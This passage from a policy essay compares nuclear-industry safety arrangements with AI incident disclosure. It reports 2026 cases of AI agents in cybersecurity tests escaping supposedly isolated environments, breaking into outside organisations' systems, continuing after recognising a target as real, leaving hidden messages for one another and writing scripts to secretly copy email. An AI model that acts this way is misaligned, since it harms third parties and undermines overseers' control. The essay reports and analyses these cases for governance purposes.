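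They suggested that the changes after 1979 may have suppressed moderate accidents without removing the extreme ones. This is plausible, and it fits the fact that the institutions watched daily operation closely but left flood defences and reactor design to others. But two disasters are limited evidence, and one of them happened in the Soviet Union, where INPO had no influence, before WANO existed.

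The researchers acknowledged in a 2015 draft that some of the fall in the median may come from better reporting of small accidents. Their cost estimates were also unstable. The draft put Chernobyl's damage at around $30 billion, a fraction of Fukushima's, while the published version put the two in the same range. Cost is also an imperfect measure of safety, since Three Mile Island was extremely expensive but released very little radioactive material.

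### Predicted and actual meltdowns

The benchmark in the NRC's guidance is a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, or an average of once in 10,000 years for a single reactor. There were 440 operable reactors worldwide at the end of 2024, according to World Nuclear Association's *Preface to World Nuclear Performance Report 2025* (2025). At the benchmark frequency, they would have a core damage accident about every 23 years (10,000 divided by 440).

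The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so the benchmark predicts about two accidents. There have been three well-known accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima Daiichi, or five if each melted reactor at Fukushima counts separately. Fuel also melted in the fast breeder reactor on Lake Erie in 1966 and at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980, though on a much smaller scale. The industry has done slightly or much worse than the benchmark, depending on which of these one counts.

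Three accidents in 20,000 reactor-years is about one per 6,700 reactor-years. But if accidents happen independently and at a constant rate, three is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about one per 2,300 to one per 32,000. A tenfold improvement could be hard to see in this record.

Rose and Sweeting (2016), in *How safe is nuclear power?*, estimated one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years and found little or no sign that the industry had learned from past accidents. They warned that more than one core melt could happen somewhere in the world within a decade. None happened, but even at their estimated rate there was about a 30% chance of a decade without one. Their failure to find learning is also weak evidence, because they had so few accidents to work with.

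Visualizing Energy's *What do these charts say about the safety of nuclear reactors?* reports that risk assessments in the early 2000s gave lower figures, of one core damage accident per 20,000 to 50,000 reactor-years. If those figures were right for every reactor in the world, the chance of at least one accident since 2000 would still have been roughly 20 to 45%, so Fukushima does not refute them statistically. Stronger evidence against them is that TEPCO's risk assessments left out the kind of flood that caused the accident.

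Precursors are more promising for research because there are many more of them. A later database from ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, covers 1,250 safety-significant events, according to a reference in *Generic and adaptive probabilistic safety assessment models* (2021). But analysts still need a risk model to score them.

### Why the credit is hard to divide

By the end of 1980 every American utility running or building a nuclear plant had joined INPO, so researchers had no non-members to compare with the members. The NRC's new requirements also applied to everyone at about the same time. David and colleagues report that the number of full-scale simulators rose from 12 to 71 between 1979 and 1988, and both INPO and the NRC had pushed for better training.

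Old plants also closed, which can improve the industry's averages without making any plant safer. If nine plants have one scram a year and a tenth has six, closing the tenth lowers the average from 1.5 to 1. David's study largely avoids this problem because it compares the same plants over time. Larger companies also bought single plants from small utilities and could share specialists among their plants, so the effects of competition and consolidation are hard to separate.

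Reliability also improved in other countries, where INPO had little direct authority. Better equipment and experience may explain part of this, although WANO was spreading methods similar to INPO's.

INPO's detailed criticism of individual plants probably improved their routine operation. This criticism and the timing of the improvement are the strongest evidence for INPO's contribution. But some of the results also depended on the NRC's power to shut a plant, as at Peach Bottom.

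### Can organisations learn to avoid rare accidents?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will have serious accidents however well people run them. In a reactor, failures can combine in ways nobody expects, which he called interactive complexity. They can also spread too quickly for anyone to intervene, which he called tight coupling. Safety devices may make matters worse by adding more parts that can interact.

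Three Mile Island fits Perrow's theory well, since several small faults combined to confuse the crew. Davis-Besse and Fukushima fit it less well, because in both cases the company had years to act on the warnings. Symptom-based procedures also weaken part of his argument, because a crew can keep the core covered without understanding how the failures combined. But he claimed only that such accidents are inevitable and did not say how often they would happen, so a lower accident rate would not prove him wrong.

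The political scientist Scott Sagan doubted that organisations learn well enough from their mistakes. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993) he studied false alarms and near-accidents involving American nuclear weapons, and found that people often covered up mistakes or drew reassuring conclusions from them. The causes of the incidents were ambiguous, officials wanted to avoid blame, and secrecy kept outsiders from checking. Researchers at Berkeley had reached more hopeful conclusions by studying aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where crews train constantly and report errors.

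The nuclear record gives some support to both. Plants learned to avoid unplanned outages, which happened often and cost money each time. They learned much less reliably about rare dangers, where a company could ignore a warning for years without consequences. The false records at Davis-Besse and TEPCO are close to what Sagan described.

### What the response cost

Inspection was cheap. INPO's 1985 budget was $44 million, less than half a million dollars per reactor. David and colleagues estimated that the 27 plants with significantly fewer outages saved $48 million a year in replacement electricity, although losses rose at the plants that did not improve.

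Regulation became more expensive after Three Mile Island. Rust and Rothwell (1995), in *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime*, treat the accident as the start of a sudden and lasting increase in safety regulation, at a time when state commissions were also refusing more often to let utilities recover their costs. The undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island stayed shut until 1985. American utilities cancelled dozens of planned reactors after the accident, but they were already cancelling many before it because demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected and borrowing had become expensive.

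When a reactor closes, something else has to supply the electricity. The Tennessee Valley Authority shut two large nuclear plants in 1985 over safety concerns, and the economist Edson Severnini found in 2017 that coal plants replaced most of the lost output. Where pollution rose most, babies' average birth weight fell by about 5%. Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated in 2019 that Germany's nuclear phase-out caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mainly through air pollution from fossil fuels. Matthew Neidell and colleagues estimated the same year that higher electricity prices after Japan shut its reactors led to at least 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014, because people heated their homes less.

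These figures depend heavily on what would have happened otherwise, including which fuel would have replaced nuclear power. Germany first planned to leave nuclear power years before Fukushima, so the accident did not cause all of those deaths. The World Nuclear Association's *Global nuclear electricity generation reaches record high for second year running* estimates that nuclear plants have avoided 97 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide since 1970 compared with coal, but only 44 billion compared with gas.

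Closing plants also caused most of the deaths, and that is a different policy from inspecting them or sharing warnings. Some closures were justified, since a regulator that never shuts a plant has little power over a company like Philadelphia Electric. But Japan shut down its whole fleet, including plants that had survived the tsunami safely, after one company failed to protect its own plant. If peer review prevents even one such accident, much of its benefit may come from keeping other companies' reactors open.

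## How AI developers disclose and share incidents

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, had several precursors in 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google were testing or training AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision, when some of the agents got into the systems of outside organisations. No injuries have been reported. Three days after OpenAI admitted its part in the first case, Anthropic had found three more in its own records. No American law clearly required either company to disclose anything, and Meta and Google confirmed their cases only after journalists had found out.

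### Five cases

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several models could break into computer systems, with some of their usual safeguards switched off. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents escaped a test environment that should have been isolated from the internet and broke into Hugging Face's servers to look for the test's answers. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and announced it on 16 July. On 19 July an alert led OpenAI to discover that agents had also taken over some of its own research computers, and it connected the two events the next day.

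Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company searched 141,006 of its test runs and found six in which its Claude models had gained access to real systems belonging to three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the test environment, supplied by a contractor called Irregular, had a live connection. Anthropic could reach only two of the organisations at first, and neither had noticed the access.

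Irregular, an Israeli company, also tested models for Meta and Google. A Meta model got into one outside company, and Google's Gemini got into three. Google says Gemini stopped in each case once it had identified the company as real, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026).

In the fifth case, an OpenAI agent got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that OpenAI told the Australian government a month after discovering the breach, by writing to a general public inbox. This was 84 days after the breach, according to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, so OpenAI probably took seven or eight weeks to notice it.

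| Case | Event | Developer knew | Affected party told | Public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | Hugging Face found it first; OpenAI made contact on 20 or 21 July | 16 July from Hugging Face; 21 July from OpenAI |
| Anthropic and three organisations | From April | 24 July | 27 July, though one was still out of reach on 30 July | 30 July, from Anthropic |
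| Meta and one company | Unclear | Late July | Unclear | About 5 August, from The Information, then Meta |
| Google and three companies | May | Late July | Unclear | 18 September, from the Wall Street Journal, then Google |
| OpenAI and Australian Medicare | 84 days before OpenAI told the government | About a month before it told the government | 84 days after the event | By 23 September, in press reports |

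OpenAI handled its two cases differently. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) published what it called preliminary findings about Hugging Face, and it added dated updates in the following weeks. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, defends this practice because dated corrections preserve what a company knew and when. In the Medicare case, OpenAI waited to finish its internal investigation before disclosing the incident, and later apologised for waiting. WANO's members have long reported in two steps, sending a first notice before they know the cause and a full analysis afterwards.

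### How one disclosure led to others

Anthropic says it began its search on 23 July because of OpenAI's statement two days earlier. The records of the April incidents had existed for about three months, but nobody had looked through them for this problem. Spot checks would probably have missed it, since only six runs, about one in 23,500, were affected. Someone who read 1,000 runs at random would have had roughly a 4% chance of seeing one of them.

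OpenAI's agents had used a previously unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated environment. Anthropic's tests were different, which also gave it an excuse not to search its records, but it searched them and found a different fault. American nuclear companies were slower to apply the lesson of the cracked nozzle at Bugey, and TEPCO dismissed the flood at Madras because of its low rating. However, searching stored records is much cheaper than inspecting a reactor head, and the publicity about Hugging Face gave Anthropic a strong reason to find any problem before someone else did.

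Anthropic's account is partly a defence of the company. Anthropic says the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the model, and stresses that its newest model stopped when it found that a target was real. But it also reports that an older model, Opus 4.7, kept going after identifying the target as real in its written reasoning. Other developers can learn more from this detail than from a statement that the fault has been fixed.

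The July search covered only cybersecurity tests. In October Anthropic disclosed that a model practising on a copy of a government form had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department's real website. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) dates the submissions to May and August. Some therefore came after Anthropic had learned that its models could mistake real systems for practice ones, but before it had applied that lesson to other kinds of tests.

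### The contractor they shared

Irregular confirmed on 18 September that the breaches in its tests were all part of the same issue and that it had told the developers in late July, according to The Business Times' *Google joins OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta in disclosing AI hacks*. This was a common-mode failure, in which a single fault affected three rival companies that had each arranged an outside test of their models.

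The Irish Times linked Irregular to the Hugging Face breach, but OpenAI describes the test involved in the breach as internal. According to Dubach, OpenAI later said that incidents involving Irregular were separate. OpenAI's account is more convincing because its agents had to break out of their environment, while the models in Irregular's tests already had an open connection.

Anthropic told Irregular about its three incidents on 27 July, and Irregular told Google at the end of the month. These dates suggest that the first disclosure led to the second. Without OpenAI's statement, Google might have remained unaware of its breaches for much longer. If Anthropic or Irregular had noticed the first incident in April, Irregular could have closed the connection before Gemini used it in May.

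A shared contractor can pass on a warning quickly because it knows who else has the same equipment. Nuclear reactor vendors were in a similar position, although Westinghouse did not use it well after the incident at Beznau. But Irregular's clients decided what the public heard. *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (Huo, 2026), an American radio report, described Meta's statement as very brief and vague.

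Google said nothing publicly for about seven weeks. It told the three companies and notified authorities, but saw no need to announce the incident because the model had done no damage. It also said its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Westinghouse's analysts reasoned similarly about the incident at Beznau. Google's silence probably did little harm to other developers' tests, since Anthropic had described the fault on 30 July and Irregular was fixing it. But Google withheld evidence about how Gemini behaved when it encountered real systems, which researchers could have compared with Claude's behaviour.

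### Warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI had its own precursors before July. Agents that should have been working separately had found a way to leave messages for one another, and some had reached the internet. An internal team saw signs of both in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 5 July OpenAI opened a security investigation after an outage, fixed several faults and restarted the tests. The people leading the response did not realise what the agents' messages meant.

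These warnings got past the first of the six steps but failed at the second and third, which are analysis and passing the finding on. This all happened within one company in about six weeks. An agreement to share incidents with rivals would not have helped, because OpenAI did not yet understand what it would have been sharing.

OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate independently. They published 91 pages, but OpenAI had asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July, as Fortune (2026) reported. This excluded the warnings in May and June. To its credit, OpenAI disclosed those warnings itself, but outsiders have only its own account of why the staff did not act. INPO was in a better position at Peach Bottom in 1987 because Zack Pate had insisted on seeing the utility's interview records.

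In November OpenAI named four outside assessors, including METR. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the assessors will get access to unreleased models, training data and the researchers responsible. This access is much wider than METR and Redwood's week of evidence, although OpenAI still chose the assessors and agreed with them on the subjects.

### Where developers can report

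| Channel | What it covers | Deadline | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement, 2025 | Vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities | None announced | Other member companies |
| California's SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | State authorities |
| New York and Illinois laws, from 2027 | Essentially the same incidents as in California | 72 hours | State authorities |
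| EU AI Act | "Serious incidents" | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code of practice | The EU's AI Office |
| Public incident databases | Mostly incidents already in the press | None | Anyone |

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, has an agreement that lets members warn one another privately. This should suit cases like Irregular's, but outsiders cannot tell how much members use it. Anthropic says OpenAI's public statement, rather than a private warning, prompted its search.

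California's law defines critical safety incidents narrowly. Three of the four kinds require death, injury or a catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this reveals a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, reports that state officials said the Hugging Face case fell below the threshold. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the American states' definition. A similar rule for nuclear plants would have required a report on Chernobyl but not on Beznau.

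As far as is known, OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident only to the EU, where the AI Office found the report insufficient and opened an investigation. Fischer and Presta doubt that OpenAI had to report at all, because the AI Act's definition of a serious incident concentrates on death, injury, damage to critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights and serious harm to property. The European Commission's guidance adds cybersecurity breaches but is not binding. The code of practice gives its signatories five days to report a serious breach, but Meta has refused to sign it. GovAI points out that even a full report would not oblige anyone to investigate independently or to tell other developers what went wrong.

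The US government began to build its own process in October. After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, the White House's Super Intelligence Force said that developers must report incidents immediately. Hoefer reports that it then put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a way to report them. Three federal agencies also published voluntary practices for handling incidents. The legal force of the reporting requirement is doubtful, since in late November Fischer and Presta still could find no federal law that clearly required companies to report breakouts.

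Public databases depend on what companies and journalists reveal. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor with AI-generated summaries of news reports. It has two conflicting records of the Meta case. OECD's *Meta AI Model Exploits Security Flaw and Invades External Systems During Testing* (2026) lists changes to the other company's systems as harm to property, while OECD's *Meta AI Model Causes Security Breach During Testing* (2026) says no damage occurred. The claim about changes comes from one unnamed person in Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*. An engineer looking for precursors could not tell from either record whether the incident caused damage.

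California requires large AI developers to give employees an internal channel for reporting concerns anonymously, and the EU's AI Office has accepted confidential tips since late 2025. Both are mainly for people who suspect their employer of breaking the law or creating a serious danger. Neither gives engineers a routine way to describe a mistake so that engineers at other companies can avoid it.

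### The price of candour

A company that publishes its mistakes also helps people who want to sue it. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August over the Hugging Face case. California sued the company in November, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face case one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. OpenAI had conceded in its technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", which plaintiffs could quote against it.

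Some of this pressure is useful, because a company that expects no consequences has less reason to fix problems. But a developer's lawyers may well decide that it is safer to stay silent, as Google did for seven weeks. GovAI proposes testing safe harbours, which would give companies some legal protection for early and candid reports, and requiring companies to report near misses as well. Each proposal depends on the other, because near misses are the incidents a company can most easily keep secret.

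On 18 November, OpenAI voluntarily disclosed one near miss, in which an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. The agent never ran them, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. OpenAI suggested a possible cause in the model's training but said it was uncertain. No existing American law appears to have required the report, which gave other developers something specific to look for.

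Most of these channels were built for a few large companies. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that this leaves out agents running on freely available models. In June, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that such models could power a program that spreads from one device to another. When anyone can download the model, there may be no developer watching the agent and nobody with a duty to report incidents. The organisations it breaks into would have to report them, but the two that Anthropic contacted in July had not noticed anything.

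### The channel between the United States and China

On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, together with a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". In a statement the next day, China called the dialogue the China-U.S. AI Dialogue. The two governments planned another exchange by November. Neither appears to have announced using the channel for an incident.

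Such a channel could be valuable even if the governments shared no technical lessons. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese ministry, as one broke into Australia's Medicare portal, China might take it for a deliberate attack, and a quick call could prevent a dangerous response. Like the 1986 notification convention, the channel depends on each government knowing what has happened on its own territory and being willing to admit it. OpenAI probably did not notice the Medicare break-in for seven or eight weeks, and when the channel was announced, the US government had no process for collecting such reports from American developers.

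## Which nuclear arrangements could work among AI developers

Circulating event reports is the nuclear industry arrangement that AI developers could most easily copy, because their systems share faults and a useful warning can be short enough to reveal almost no secrets. Peer review could also work, but probably only if a government can stop a developer that ignores it. Making developers pay for one another's accidents would require a new law, and a notification treaty would have to cover accidents that are much harder to detect than a radioactive cloud.

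| Arrangement | What made it work in nuclear power | Do AI developers meet the condition? |
|---|---|---|
| Peer review | One accident threatened every owner, utilities rarely competed for customers, and the NRC could shut a plant | Partly: there are few companies, but they compete directly and no American regulator can clearly shut one down |
| Event reports | Plants shared designs, suppliers and faults | Largely, though some reports would reveal capabilities or help attackers |
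| Mutual liability | Congress made every reactor owner pay a share and capped it | No |
| Treaty notification | Other countries could detect a large release | Only for some incidents |

### Peer review

In the Los Angeles Times' *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026), David Victor, a professor on INPO's advisory board, proposes a similar body for AI. He credits INPO with focusing on learning about risks and leaving punishment to others. He also thinks having so few leading developers helps, because a body that began with the big companies working in the United States would already cover most of the frontier market.

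In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) draw four lessons from nuclear power and four from aviation. They argue that voluntary bodies can use developers' expertise without burdening them too much. But two of their seven recommendations are for national regulators, which suggests they do not expect industry bodies to do everything.

INPO's members accepted inspection partly because each expected to suffer if another had an accident. Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, likewise calls AI companies hostages of one another. But he also writes that if one developer pushes ahead recklessly, others may feel compelled to follow, a kind of pressure that Duke Power never faced from a careless utility.

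AI companies have also suffered little from one another's mistakes so far. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, less than four months after it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations. The nuclear industry founded INPO only after a meltdown, and Victor thinks that probably none of the AI escapes to date is serious enough to inspire a real system of self-regulation.

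Competition is a bigger difference. Most American utilities in 1979 could help one another without losing customers, and safer plants also made more money. Camacho cites 1998 MIT research that found INPO's work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. AI developers can expect some of the same benefit, since few customers want an agent that breaks into other people's computers. But developers can lose their lead if they are delayed. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus, quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors".

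In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says that Anthropic, which he runs, has tried to make AI companies compete on safety. Such competition gives developers a reason to invest in safety, but also a reason to keep good methods to themselves.

INPO borrows many of its reviewers from other plants. Victor expects few AI companies to lend their best people or risk their trade secrets, so he would hire permanent reviewers from among the many engineers who worry about the technology. Permanent reviewers would cost more than borrowed ones, and the field changes so fast that their knowledge might be out of date within a year or two after they leave a developer.

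The reviews would also have to be more frequent. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 and two more models on 9 November, 48 days later. At that pace, about fifteen rounds of new models would appear between visits two years apart. Reviewers could instead examine the company rather than each model, because its procedures for isolating tests, reading records and responding to alerts change more slowly than its products. INPO's most important findings at Peach Bottom were about management. Reviewers could also stay on site. Amodei has proposed "embedded evaluators" inside each company, which Victor compares to INPO but considers not independent enough.

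### A reviewer with no regulator behind it

INPO twice gave Peach Bottom its worst grade, but the company replaced its leaders only after the NRC shut down both reactors. Victor thinks AI's biggest problem may be that the government seems to have lost the ability to intervene credibly.

The developers' plans have moved away from government supervision. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission, as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy explain in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. New Project Media's *Google white paper outlines regulatory path for AI energy infrastructure* reports that a Google white paper also called for federal oversight of such a body.

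On 15 September OpenAI said it was working on a standards body with other developers, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later The Information reported that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned to go ahead without government oversight, after a draft executive order had failed to win enough support in the administration. Stan (2026) relays this report in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* but did not verify it. The body would set standards for testing models, reporting incidents and certifying auditors, but nobody has said how it would enforce them. The plan is modeled on FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, but has no equivalent of the SEC, the government agency that oversees FINRA.

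The voluntary accord that developers signed at the White House on 29 September has a similar gap, since it has no formal means of enforcement. The signatories agreed that outside auditors would test their controls, and that an independent committee of each company's board would review the results and make sure that managers fixed any problems, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Sending the results to directors is sensible, since Zack Pate eventually had to do the same at Peach Bottom.

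In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether companies racing for market share should police themselves, and points out that Anthropic is winning the race. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) study seven American schemes for enforcing security standards in the RAND report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*. They rate an industry-led certification scheme for AI medium-low on both security and likely compliance, and government-enforced standards high on both, though these would burden developers most.

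The paper is about protecting models from theft and misuse, so its ratings apply only loosely to accidents. It also concedes that companies may follow rules more sincerely if they helped write them. INPO had this advantage, but the insurers and the NRC also backed it.

By the end of November, Amodei himself wanted more than voluntary measures. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for legislation. They include independent audits and a government power to block training or releases, according to *AI leaders beg* (Ya Libnan, 2026), a reprint of an Axios article. In reply, David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the proposal "regulatory capture", arguing that large developers can absorb fixed costs that small ones cannot.

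Congress could partly answer Sacks's objection by covering only the largest developers, but that would leave out many small models, including open ones, which anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. Reviewers could at least examine how a large developer tests an open model before releasing it. This review matters more for open models than for closed ones because a developer can't withdraw an open model after release.

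### Event reports

Nuclear plant operators learn from events at one another's plants because they use similar equipment and make similar mistakes. AI developers have enough in common to learn from one another in the same way. In 2026, one contractor's faulty test environment affected three competing developers, and models trained by similar methods probably share faults too.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) compares reporting in nine American industries, including nuclear power, aviation and pesticides. It finds that few schemes both produce safety lessons and hold companies to account, because people are reluctant to voluntarily report mistakes to an agency that can fine them. The American aviation regulator solved this by handing its voluntary scheme to NASA, which has no power over airlines and can promise anonymity and some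 protection from liability.

AI developers face lawsuits over incidents they have disclosed, so they need something similar. An agency with no power to punish could collect reports of near misses, while a regulator separately required reports of serious harm. Wei and Heim add that a regulator may not want voluntary reports, since a long list of incidents can make it look ineffective.

Incident reports on openly released models could come from several sources, as reports of pesticide poisoning do. Farm workers, doctors, hospitals and poison control centres each see different poisoning cases, so American agencies gather reports from all of them. The developer of an open model may never learn what people do with it, but the organisations it harms and the companies that host it might.

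The speed of AI development is a weaker objection to event reports than to peer review. A report's details about one model may be out of date within months, but its lessons can still apply to later models, because staff can isolate a test badly or ignore an alert with any model.

Secrecy is a stronger objection. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new attack on the mathematics behind new encryption standards. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing power, but it alarmed cryptographers enough that they set up an emergency review group. Rivals also learned something from the disclosure about what the unreleased models could do.

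Secrecy matters more for AI developers than it usually did in nuclear power because people may deliberately misuse models. Many criminals would like to know how to get round a model's safeguards, whereas few people who read about a stuck valve want to cause a meltdown. Wei and Heim therefore distinguish safety hazards, which developers need to share to learn from them, from security vulnerabilities, which can be dangerous to share. Secrecy can also do harm, as it did when the American B.5.b instructions never reached the crews at Fukushima.

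### What antitrust law allows

AI developers compete directly, so they have to be more careful than utilities about what they tell one another. But officials quoted in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* mostly think the law already lets developers cooperate on safety. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said legitimate work on safety and security needs no exemption. Stanley Woodward, the division's current head, offered to meet with any leading developer that has a concern. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, was more suspicious: "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging."

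In 2014 the US Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission said that companies were unlikely to break antitrust law by sharing technical information about cyber threats, if they did it properly. Reports of a model's vulnerabilities or a faulty test environment would fit this policy well. An agreement on when to release models or how fast to improve them is much closer to what a cartel does, whatever the motive. Peer review falls in between, because a reviewer on loan from a rival could learn about a company's unreleased products.

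Developers can ask the Justice Department to examine a specific plan in advance. Its answer might persuade a court but would not bind one, so states and private plaintiffs could still sue. Developers who agree to slow down would face a real risk of such suits, but that risk does little to justify keeping quiet about a fault.

### Mutual liability

The blogger aashishreddy finds two main obstacles to AI developers sharing the cost of accidents, as reactor owners do under the Price-Anderson Act. Insurers could study reactors because reactor designs changed slowly, but AI models change quickly and have no record of catastrophes for insurers to learn from. Courts could also trace harm to a reactor more easily than they could trace a biological attack to advice that a model gave several steps earlier.

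Private insurers covered reactors in the 1950s without reliable estimates of the damage an accident could cause, by limiting what they would pay. AI insurers could start in the same way despite the shortage of data, first covering losses that are easy to count, such as the cost of cleaning up after a break-in. aashishreddy would also have the government cover the largest losses and have insurers assess a developer's overall practices instead of each model.

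A pool of AI developers would have few members. At the 1988 maximum of $63 million per reactor, a hundred reactors could raise $6.3 billion. To match that, five developers would each have to be liable for about $1.3 billion. That liability would give them a far stronger reason to inspect one another than utilities had in 1979. But a fault common to several developers could leave most of the pool in trouble at once.

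Only a law could make rivals join such an arrangement, and it would have to settle who pays for misuse. If a criminal removes the safeguards from an open model, the model's developer may be too small to pay for the damage. Liability also does not reliably prevent carelessness, since TEPCO, which ran the Fukushima plant, was careless even though its liability was unlimited.

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, suggests a smaller financial commitment. Developers, cloud companies and government agencies would file plans with a public authority, stating what they would do if certain events happened. They could also post bonds, which they would lose if one of those events happened and they failed to act. Nobody would have to put a price on a catastrophe, but someone outside the company would have to be able to tell that the event had happened.

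### Notifying other countries

Neighbouring countries' radiation monitors can detect a nuclear accident, which puts pressure on the country responsible to report it. AI incidents often lack this pressure. Some of the organisations that AI agents broke into in 2026 didn't notice until the developer told them.

Mengesha values the IAEA's event scale because governments do not have to agree on what its terms mean during a crisis. AI incidents are harder to classify. A cyberattack might disable the safety controls of a biological laboratory, for example, or a model might copy itself to an outside computer but fail to improve itself. Governments may also have less time to respond.

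An AI agreement could leave governments less room to decide what is significant than the 1986 convention does. Like the European Community's 1987 rule, it could use triggers that need little judgement. One trigger might be that an agent entered a system in the other country without permission. Another might be that a developer lost control of a model and therefore shut it down.

### What American and Chinese developers could exchange

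The Cold War is an encouraging precedent, but a limited one because WANO's founders met when it was nearly over and Chernobyl had already happened. INPO's current programmes with nuclear plants in China, reported by Nuclear News, are arguably more relevant. But a power station gives its owner little military advantage, whereas an AI model that writes office software may also be able to find weaknesses in an enemy's computers.

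Even so, a developer can often describe a fault without explaining how to build the model. The warning other plants needed from Beznau about the misleading water level would have fitted in a sentence and revealed no valuable secrets. Similarly, the main lesson of the contractor's 2026 tests was to check whether a supposedly isolated test environment had a live internet connection.

| Fact about an incident | What it could give away | Who could safely receive it |
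|---|---|---|
| A test environment was connected to the internet | Almost nothing | Everyone |
| Staff dismissed an alert, and why | A weakness in monitoring, until the developer fixes it | Everyone, after the fix |
| The model carried on after it recognised a real target | Something about its behaviour, little about how to build it | Everyone |
| The software flaw that an agent used to escape | A tool for attackers | The software's maker first, others after a repair |
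| The exact wording that defeats a model's safeguards | A recipe for misuse | Only developers who need it to protect their own models |
| Training methods and unreleased test scores | Help for a competitor or a foreign military | Nobody outside the company and its auditors |

A Chinese developer that received the first kind of warning could check its own test environments, so it would not have to trust the American company that sent the warning. A promise to slow down is much harder to verify. In November Anthropic said it had postponed the training of its next model by at least six weeks, but Tech Trenches pointed out that nobody outside the company had seen the original date. Developers in the two countries could therefore exchange reports of faults long before they trusted each other enough to agree on a pace of development.

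A report can still reveal that a company was running a certain kind of test. An intermediary could combine several incidents and remove the names, as WANO's topic reports combine events from several plants. But each country has only a handful of leading developers, so readers would often guess who was involved.

The two countries also collect different information. Wei and Heim report that since 2023 China has required AI services to tell the government about illegal content and to give users a way to report problems, while California's law is mainly about catastrophic harm. Neither set of records is likely to contain many of the engineering mistakes that developers most need to share.

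Mengesha considers a global system unrealistic while governments distrust one another, and would start with domestic schemes, pairs of friendly countries or groups of companies. Their procedures would need to be compatible enough to connect later, but their rules could differ. The United States and China could reasonably start with a short shared form, which could record what an AI agent was supposed to do, what it did, which safeguard failed and how the developer found out.
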